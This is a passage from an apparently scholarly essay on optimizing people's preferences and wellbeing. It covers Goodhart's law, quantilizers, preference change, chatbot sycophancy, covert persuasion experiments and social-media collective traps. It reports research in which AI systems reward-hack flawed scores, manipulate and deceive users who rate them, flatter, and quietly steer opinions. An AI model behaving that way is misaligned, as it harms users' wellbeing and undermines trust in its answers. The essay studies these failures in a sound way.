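Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care about four things: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The feed's algorithm pursues only two of them. Whichever two it pursues, the total value rises for a while, then falls below where it started.

The assumptions leave out some things that protect people in ordinary life. If the woman wanted no more than 64 units of work, a maximizer would have no reason to cut back her friendships beyond that point. It would also keep some of them if her friends helped her work, perhaps by cheering her up or finding her clients. People who care mostly about one thing often keep the rest of their lives going for reasons like these. A more powerful maximizer might not need the friends, though, if it could find the clients itself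 and lift her mood with a drug.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. A robot could hold the unmentioned attributes at their present levels, which in the example would stop it at (64, 36). Or the person could keep revising the robot's function so that the robot works on whatever currently does the most good per unit. Friendships do more good per unit than work once x passes 36, so the two could end up with 50 units each and a wellbeing of 14.1, the highest possible. But this woman would never make the revision, because she doesn't care about her friendships.

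### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it to control things. People now usually cite a later version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Here the goal is wellbeing and the measure is the utility function, which may record a person's preferences perfectly and still measure her wellbeing imperfectly.

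In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise. If a woman ranks fifty apartments by how much she wants them, the one at the top is probably good, but she has probably also overrated it. Every inexact measure has this problem, which makes the result less good than it looks but not necessarily bad.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to conditions where the score's old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low above the speeds they are built for, so a rule linking readings to damage could work on ordinary days and fail in a storm. The woman's work and friendships are an example because her utility and wellbeing rose together only while there was waste to use up. The same problem occurs in language models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes them toward outputs that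 were rare in their evaluators' training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure doesn't change the goal. Suppose someone most wants to go dancing in weeks when she is well rested, and those are also her best weeks. Taking her dancing every night won't make her rested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that scores answers may learn to reward length, and training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In the extreme case, someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. A maximizer could do this by changing what a person prefers.

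*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with different aims. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them to collect it. A maximizer acting for Mollie would not have different aims, but it might buy things for her from companies that know how it chooses. Those companies would have an incentive to design products that rank high in her utility function, whether or not they did her any good, much as the casinos did with time-on-device.

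### The best of a million options

Regressional Goodhart alone is fairly harmless. Write a person's utility as u = w + e, where w is her wellbeing and e is everything else that makes her rank an option highly. Suppose w and e are independent and normally distributed, and the correlation between u and w is 0.8. The best of a million options by utility will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Its expected wellbeing is

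0.8 × 4.9 ≈ 3.9

standard deviations above average. The option with the highest wellbeing would have given her 4.9, so she misses something, but she is still far better off than with a typical option. There is practically no chance that the winner is worse for her than average. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the expected gain would be about 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Among the very best options by utility, the correlation between utility and wellbeing shrinks toward zero, so utility hardly helps to choose between them. But the average wellbeing these options produce keeps rising as the selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this remains true when w and e are correlated, as long as w varies more than e.

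This reassuring result depends on the tails of the distributions. Suppose the correlation is still 0.8 but e is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. For instance, the chance that e exceeds a given size might fall by a factor of eight whenever the size doubles. Among a million options, the largest e will then typically be about 100 times the standard deviation of wellbeing, and the next largest about 70 times. Wellbeing ranges only from about −5 to 5, so it has almost no influence on which option is chosen.

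| How the maximizer chooses | Expected wellbeing if e is normal | Expected wellbeing if e is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the best 10% by utility | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| At random from the best 1% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| The best of a million | 3.9 | 0.04 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If e is independent of w and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of w, then the expected wellbeing of the options above a utility threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. That average could be bad for the person, because it covers everything the maximizer could do, and most of those options might be much worse for her than her present life. If e instead has a light enough tail and wellbeing has no upper limit, expected wellbeing rises without limit as the threshold rises.

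The outcome can also be worse than average. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal tends to be low when e is large, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. This is worrying for wellbeing because some of the things people crave most intensely may leave them worst off.

It isn't clear how heavy the tail of e is for actual people. Respondents to the American survey valued a point of children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect, which suggests that a few concerns can far outweigh the rest. But a parent's concern for her children may be partly about her own good, and those figures describe small changes, not the distribution of everything a maximizer could do.

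Researchers can study the question more easily in AI systems. A common method is to generate many answers and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, a program trained to predict people's judgments. In simulations of this method, *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that quality improves steadily for up to 512 answers when the scoring errors are normally distributed. When the errors were sufficiently heavy-tailed, quality eventually fell at all six tested levels of correlation between score and quality. A stronger correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller but did not prevent it.

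Normal distributions don't guarantee a good result either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that wrong answers can dominate the top scores even if they score lower on average, as long as their scores vary enough. Training can also go wrong without obvious warning. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model learned to earn rewards for features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 scored answers, its reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of what the researchers wanted stayed near zero.

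El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how much selection is safe. They warn that with heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.99 between the measure and the goal may not justify selecting more strictly than the best 14 percent, and that safely taking the best 1 percent could require a correlation of 0.99995. In the table's example, selecting the best 10 percent still helped at a correlation of 0.8, so the limit depends on the exact distributions. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. That seems right if people know only the correlation in ordinary cases, but checking the goal itself during optimization might still show them when to stop.

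### A platform with no bad motives

A platform might not be able to tell whether it is making its users better off, because it sees what they do and not how well off they are. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its user happy. The platform assumes that the longer she stays, the more she is getting out of it.

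Their user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Each item she sees has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next. If it doesn't, her deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that her deliberate self still wants more, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item she wants is worth v on average, and she could always spend the same time on something else worth 1. If she visits at all, then on average

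her utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p),

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each line comes from the part of the visit she wanted, and the second from the items she sits through after she has had enough. Suppose v = 3 and q = 0.8, so that she wants five items on average. As the platform makes its content harder to put down, this happens:

| p | Items seen | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
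| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

If p goes any higher, she expects to lose by visiting, so she quits. The longest visits therefore give her no net benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always holds when only p varies. The platform would seem more and more successful until the user suddenly left.

Longer visits can also mean that the content has improved, and the platform can't tell which explanation is right from the length of a visit alone. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl. Guests who finished a salad would probably like more, but a guest who finished the potato chips may hope that nobody refills the bowl. They prove that maximizing time works nearly as well as maximizing utility if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform could check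 whether these conditions hold by asking people how long they had meant to stay. It shouldn't just minimize the time people regret, though, because it could do that by driving them away.

The model is a good argument against maximizing a function that fits a person's choices, but not against maximizing her preferences, since maximizing what her deliberate self wants would mean setting p to 0. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self is right, and a hedonist might count any pleasure the impulsive self gets from the extra items. Their user also limits her losses by quitting when she expects one, but Mollie didn't quit, so her losses had no such limit.

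The audit of Twitter fits the model reasonably well, since users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement algorithm chose for them. Chatbots may have a related problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and wellbeing, says developers still train these models mostly on short-term signals of what users prefer, so a response counts as a success if the user endorses it at the end of a turn. It recommends also measuring delayed outcomes, such as whether the user comes to regret the advice.

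### Whether a complete function avoids the problem

Someone might reply that all these failures come from using a substitute for what the person really wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that better optimization is surely justified if the objective completely represents a person's goals. A true utility function does, so their theorem can't show that maximizing it goes against her goals.

The reply is correct about her goals, but a function can include everything she cares about and still leave out something that is good for her. Whether it does depends on the theory of wellbeing. A preference-satisfaction theorist would reject the formula √x + √y, because friendships the woman doesn't care about would do her no good. An objective list theorist could accept the formula as it is. A hedonist could too, if the woman enjoys her friends' company more than she realizes, like the students who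 thought about their dormitories and forgot about their roommates.

Almost everyone cares at least a little about her friends, and even a little makes a large difference. If the woman's utility were 3√x + √y, she would be giving friendships a third of the weight they deserve. The maximizer would then choose (90, 10), and her wellbeing would be 12.6, much closer to the best possible 14.1 than to 10. With square roots, the less time she has for friends, the more she wants to keep what is left. If her utility were x + 0.9y, she would value friendships almost as highly as work, but the maximizer would still choose (100, 0). So getting the function's shape roughly right at the extremes, where people have little experience to inform their preferences, matters more than getting its weights exactly right.

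A complete utility function can also include things that don't affect the person's wellbeing. Suppose the woman does give work and friendships their proper weight, but cares equally about a forest she will never visit. Her utility is √x + √y + √z, where z is what goes to the forest. The maximizer gives each a third of the 100 units, which leaves her with a wellbeing of 11.5. She may be right to want this, just as the father may have been right to put his sons first. But she is worse off than she could have been, even though the function is complete and the maximization is perfect.

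### Stopping short of the maximum

Since much of the damage happens near the top, one approach is to satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough, instead of maximizing. If the standard is x ≥ 64, both (64, 36) and (100, 0) are good enough, and the rule doesn't favor the first. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold model could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. With heavy tails, a very high standard would therefore bring expected wellbeing back to the average.

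Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful alternative to a maximizer, called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This is meant to keep it among typical actions, which, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), avoid extremal Goodhart.

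A quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the original distribution does, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions people take in the woman's position would wreck her friendships, and that action also has the highest utility. A maximizer would take it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most once in 1,000 choices on average, but with ten independent choices a day, the chance that it would do so at least once in a year could be as high as 97 percent.

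Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the utility function leaves out. Without one, the original actions might be fine on average only because a few wonderful ones make up for many harmful ones, and the quantilizer might select the harmful ones. Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks. On all three, a full optimizer exploited the flawed reward and did worse than the quantilizers. In one task, it trained a hopping robot to lean forward, which the reward favored, and the robot fell over. Quantilizers clearly beat imitation of human players on the hopping task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

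Holding back gives the person less wellbeing when full maximization would have been safe. In the normal case above, picking at random from the best 10 percent gives her 1.4 standard deviations of wellbeing instead of 3.9. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that limiting optimization would restrict a system's abilities across the board and probably wouldn't be worth it. In the heavy-tailed case, however, the same rule gives 1.4 instead of almost nothing. A planner who didn't know which case he was in would have good reason to accept the smaller gain in the normal case.

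Quantilizers protect people only from rare mistakes. Suppose Mollie plays video poker three evenings in ten, and a utility function that fits her choices ranks those evenings highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that drew on her own habits would pick video poker every evening. If it drew on the habits of a population that spent one evening in a thousand that way, it would pick video poker at most one evening in a hundred. Somebody would have to decide whose habits to use, and her utility function doesn't determine that choice.

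## When the maximizer changes what people prefer

A maximizer can satisfy a person's preference by changing the preference instead of her circumstances. If a woman in a city apartment wants a house by the sea, the maximizer could buy her the house or persuade her to love the apartment. Either would leave her living where she prefers to live, and persuading her may be easier.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did. So the assistant soothes her, and soon she is happily ordering fast food. Alice really is satisfied, but she would have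 been horrified at the start to learn how things would turn out.

In another of their examples, a person and a robot make soup together in a video game. Each soup requires three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, so a person who prefers delivering onions gets to do her preferred job more often. If she prefers delivering plates, the robot can block her from them until she gives up and delivers onions instead. Carroll and colleagues assume that people come to like a job by doing it, so her preferences soon become easier to satisfy.

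A maximizer can exploit this loophole if it has to satisfy whatever preferences a person has at the time. Having it maximize her present utility function mostly prevents this, if that function ranks whole futures, including what she will want in them. The maximizer then gains nothing by changing her preferences unless the change leads to a future she already ranks higher, and Alice would rank the soothing low. But it would also keep following her present function after she had changed her mind for good reasons. It is hard to see why the preferences she happened to have on the day the maximizer started work should have so much authority.

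### Ten days with Bob and Diana

In the standard model of an AI system that acts over time, a single reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the function itself change. They write R_θ for the reward function of a person in the state of mind θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they allow the system's actions to change θ. The system still maximizes a total,

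R_θ(a₁) + R_θ(a₂) + … + R_θ(aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are its actions, but its designer now has to decide which θ to use in each term.

Suppose that every day a system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day, and if it doesn't, he is his usual self. The usual Bob rates a day alone at 10 and a day of conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a day alone at −100 and a day of theories at 100. If he starts out as his usual self, the totals over ten days are:

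| Preferences that count | Total if the system leaves him alone | Total if it shows him theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| His initial ones | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he has on each day | 100 | 800 |
| His final ones | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that scores each day by the preferences Bob has that day will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Doing so scores -100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine. Over two days, changing him would score less than leaving him alone (0 against 20), but over three days it would score more (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change only once. If her average daily score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her, because a daily gain eventually outweighs any fixed loss.

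Scoring by Bob's final preferences is even worse. The system would show him the theories even if it had only one day, because it would be scored by the preferences it had just given him.

His initial preferences protect him here, but only because he started out as his usual self. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, and would have drawn him back in if he recovered.

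Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to. These numbers are the same as Bob's. A system that follows initial preferences leaves her alone, and one that follows current or final preferences nudges her. Many people would like a system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

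It is fair to object that the numbers leave out something important, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false, but anyone who does so accepts that the two people's preferences don't settle what to do. They have to add a judgment that believing falsehoods is bad for Bob, or that exercise is good for Diana.

A designer could instead have the system follow the preferences a person has in one state of mind, perhaps the one she would endorse on reflection. This protects Bob if his reflective self resembles his usual one, but identifying that self raises all the difficulties with informed preferences again. This approach also doesn't prevent unwanted changes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant talks him into becoming one, he will hate it. A system that follows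 his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Using the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help either. It would protect Bob, but a feed that optimizes only for the next click will keep showing clickbait, even if this leaves its readers disillusioned and harder to please later.

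Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob and Derek, but the tired Diana objects to the nudges, so she stays on the couch. The rule would permit tutoring if the pupil was glad of the lessons both before and after them. But Carroll and colleagues admit that it will often permit no action.

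### Which self decides

People faced this problem long before AI systems, for instance when deciding whether to have a child. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends the aggregate utility solution. His later summary, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. On his view, she should choose by a weighted average of their utilities, much as a committee might combine its members' views.

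In a simple version of this using Carroll and colleagues' numbers, the usual Bob gets a weight of w and the conspiracy theorist gets 1 − w. Over ten days, leaving Bob alone scores 100w − 1,000(1 − w), and showing him the theories scores −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w). The system leaves him alone only if w is more than about 0.65. As with the one dose of medicine for two people, the result depends on the scale of the numbers. If we double all of the conspiracy theorist's numbers, w has to be more than about 0.78.

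Pettigrew's proposal seems reasonable for a woman deciding whether to become a mother. She has to weigh her present values against her future ones, and ignoring either would be odd. The proposal is less suitable for a maximizer, which can influence which future selves exist. It could produce selves with strong preferences that are easy to satisfy, and those selves would then count in the average.

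In the extreme case, a maximizer might give a woman an intense love of sunrises, which will happen anyway, and remove every desire it couldn't satisfy. If wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers at the time, her life would then be about as good as a life can be. Her total of satisfied desires would also be enormous on Heathwood's view, since the sunrises genuinely attract her. A hedonist would agree that her life was very good, provided she enjoyed them. An objective list theorist could point out that she had lost her friends and her curiosity. She would presumably have refused all this if asked beforehand. That seems important, but a theory that counts only her preferences at each moment gives her refusal no weight once she no longer feels that way.

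### Training on approval

AI developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring Bob by his final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by flattering the reader or hiding a problem. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

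In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

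OpenAI called this the wrong decision. The ratings were a decent measure of what people liked, but they didn't distinguish answers that helped someone from answers that merely pleased her. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

Flattery can also change what people think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer the opposite 51 percent of the time.

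The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who got a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got a non-flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the flattering chatbot more, thought its answers were better, and were more eager to use it again. A maximizer that learned from their ratings would flatter them more, and its flattery would have helped shape the opinions behind those ratings.

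Longer use may affect what people expect from their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot and some with a neutral one. At the end, those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The difference is small and the trial was short, but the result suggests that the chatbot had raised the standard by which they judged their friends.

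The most reassuring evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was biased toward agreeing with them, and raised 63 percent more arguments for the option they favored than against it. Yet talking to it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected those people to move further apart. The chatbot seems to have told people things they hadn't considered, and they seem to have allowed for its flattery. A version instructed to flatter more brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart.

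These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues', because a flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than an honest one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that didn't flatter. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel with their sister.

How much flattery people want is less clear. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent preferred the flattering one, mostly because it made them feel understood. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise reports that people rated an objective assistant at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very flattering one at 4.47. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly differently from an ordinary chatbot,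 and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra flattery slightly less than the usual amount. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones flatter more. People seem to like about as much flattery as chatbots already provide. Competition for users may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it gives companies little reason to reduce flattery, even if users would be better off with less.

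### Covert and open persuasion

A maximizer could deliberately change someone's preferences without telling her. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that language models changed political opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. But people in such experiments usually know the topic in advance and are paid to discuss it.

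In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

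| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change could easily have been chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The effect was small partly because people's conversations gave the chatbot few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw the subject mentioned. But even among people who got the covert arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak way to persuade anyone.

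The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured that conversation's effect immediately afterward, when it was presumably strongest. They also told the covert chatbot to be subtle and changed only its instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. But they chose a topic on which people's views should be easy to change.

Although the covert chatbot's effort was restrained, its users were somewhat more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company has to worry about losing customers this way, but a maximizer that people could not leave would not. It could also choose when to raise a subject. So the experiment is good evidence that today's chatbots can't easily change political opinions in secret, but much weaker evidence about a maximizer with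 great power. The experiment also measured only opinions of one policy, and what someone wants from her own life may be easier or harder to change.

### Education and manipulation

Deliberately changing people's preferences is sometimes acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and that doctors and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape what people desire by forming their habits. If it is wrong for a maximizer to change what people prefer, schools may seem to be doing something wrong too. An assistant also couldn't obey a ban on all influence, because answering questions has some effect on what people want. So any workable rule has to distinguish acceptable changes from manipulation.

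One test is whether the person approves afterward, and some writers on nudges (small changes in how an institution presents a choice) have proposed something similar. But as Pettigrew notes, following L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, the nudge may have changed the values by which the person judges it. Bob and the woman who loves sunrises would both approve of what the system did to them.

Asking for consent beforehand works better. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance people consent to from goals somebody else sets for them. If Diana hires the trainer when she feels energetic, knowing it will bother her when she is tired, the nudges seem fine. Bob never agreed to anything, and the woman who loves sunrises wouldn't agree either. This test also rules out covert persuasion, unless the person has agreed to it in general terms.

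Consent has limits, though. Young children can't consent to learning to read, but we still think it's fine to teach them. Someone about to become a parent can consent to the change but can't fully know what it will be like. And if changing a person's preferences always requires her consent, the housewife who would turn down an education keeps the preferences she has.

Another idea is to judge the method of persuasion, allowing open argument but forbidding secrecy and lies. People can then answer back or walk away. But open argument can be a poor guide to what is true or good. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open chatbot took whichever side the person opposed. It moved opponents of basic income 0.22 standard deviations toward the policy and supporters 0.42 standard deviations away from it. Presumably at least one group moved in the wrong direction. A maximizer that argued openly,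 but always for whichever preferences were easiest to satisfy, could likewise move a person's ambitions in the wrong direction.

Kanwal and Tran require that changes in a person's values be coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, that they leave her better able to deal with an uncertain future, and that limits protect her from manipulation. These are sensible aims for a designer, but as a definition they have the same problem as Railton's benevolent adviser, because they already rely on the idea of manipulation that we wanted to explain.

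Perhaps the clearest difference between a good teacher and Alice's assistant is why they change people's preferences. A music teacher often makes her pupils harder to please, because they begin to notice wrong notes. She teaches them anyway because she thinks understanding music will make their lives better. Alice's assistant changed her preferences because the new ones were easier to satisfy, which is no reason to think they were better for her.

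A planner who used this distinction would have to know which preferences are worth having. He might then offer the housewife an education and argue for it when she refused. But he would be relying on his own view of what is good for her. Her present utility function ranks staying at home higher, and the one she would have after her studies exists only if he succeeds.

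## When everyone's preferences are maximized at once

A woman whose maximizer does everything right may still end up badly off because other people have maximizers too. Suppose everyone in her town has one that serves only its owner, and a new social media platform opens. To set aside the earlier problems, suppose also that each person's utility function measures their wellbeing exactly. Everyone's numbers are the same as hers:

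| | Everyone else is on the platform | Nobody else is on it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −10 | 5 |
| She stays off | −30 | 0 |

She is better off using the platform than staying off it, by 20 if everyone else is on it and by 5 if nobody else is. So her maximizer signs her up, and everyone else's maximizer does the same for them. They all end up at −10, although they would all have been at 0 if nobody had joined. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though none of the maximizers has miscalculated. Dismissing her maximizer wouldn't help her, because leaving the platform on her own would take her down to −30.

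### One maximizer instead of a hundred

Suppose the town has 100 people, and the effects grow in proportion to X, the share of other people who are on the platform:

utility of using it = 5 − 15X,

utility of staying off = −30X.

The first person to join gains 5, but the other 99 lose a total of 30. A single maximizer of the town's total utility would keep everyone from joining. It would use the same utility functions as the hundred separate maximizers, so the problem comes from maximizing the functions separately, not from the functions themselves.

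Giving the separate maximizers a shared goal might not be enough. Suppose each one maximized the town's total utility but treated everyone else's behavior as fixed. If the whole town is already on the platform, taking one woman off lowers her utility by 20 and raises the other 99 people's by only 15 in total. Her maximizer therefore keeps her on, and the other maximizers keep their own users on for the same reason.

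Harsanyi gave a similar example about voting. A thousand people strongly favor a measure and 800 will vote against it. If each supporter wants what is best for society, but takes the trouble to vote only when she expects her vote to be decisive, most will stay home and the measure will fail. Harsanyi concluded that people should choose a rule for everyone to follow. The maximizers could do the same by agreeing to keep everyone off the platform. But somebody would have to enforce the agreement, because a maximizer that served only its owner could gain her 5 by breaking it while the others kept it.

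### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether TikTok and Instagram trap their users in this way. They ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

They first asked how much money each user would want for deactivating her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that a computer would draw an offer at random. A selected student would get the full offer for leaving if her price was below it. If her price was above it, there would be no deal, so naming too high a price could lose her a deal she wanted.

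Next they asked her price for leaving if they had also offered the other participating students at her university money to leave. Finally, she chose whether all the participating students, including her, would leave or stay. Further choices, with money added to one option, showed how strong her preference was.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
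| Average payment she wanted if the others had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount she would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first row compares using TikTok with being the only one to leave it, so an economist who saw only that row would conclude that the platforms make their users better off. Compared with a campus where nobody uses it, though, TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user, and leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, at −$79. These two values follow the same pattern as −10 and −30 in the example. Facebook users may also have asked for more money because they would be worse off leaving alone.

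Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, why people stayed on a platform they would prefer not to exist. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76 percent of such users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. They also ran the experiment with map apps, where other people's use should matter much less. Students wanted map apps to exist, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them, so a general dislike of technology probably doesn't explain the social media results.

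The dollar figures are rough. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The campus-wide deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, so nobody found out whether it would have made students better off. Students in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of enough people signing up at about 45 percent, so they took the question seriously. Their answers to a simpler question don't fully match the payments. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users for Instagram, although a larger share of TikTok users would pay to have their platform removed from campus.

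Still, people ask for much less money to leave together than to leave alone, and the low price of leaving together is hard to explain if they use these platforms only because they enjoy them. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that encourages people to take time off social media together.

Similar traps can arise with positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how they compare with what other people have. If everyone on a street wants the biggest house, maximizing each person's preferences separately will make all the houses bigger and leave most of their owners no more satisfied. In surveys by the same researchers, summarized by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, 44 percent of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91 percent would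 prefer Apple to release a new model every other year rather than every year. These surveys are weaker evidence than the experiment because the questions were hypothetical and an iPhone owner may simply dislike paying for upgrades.

### What a sum of utilities counts

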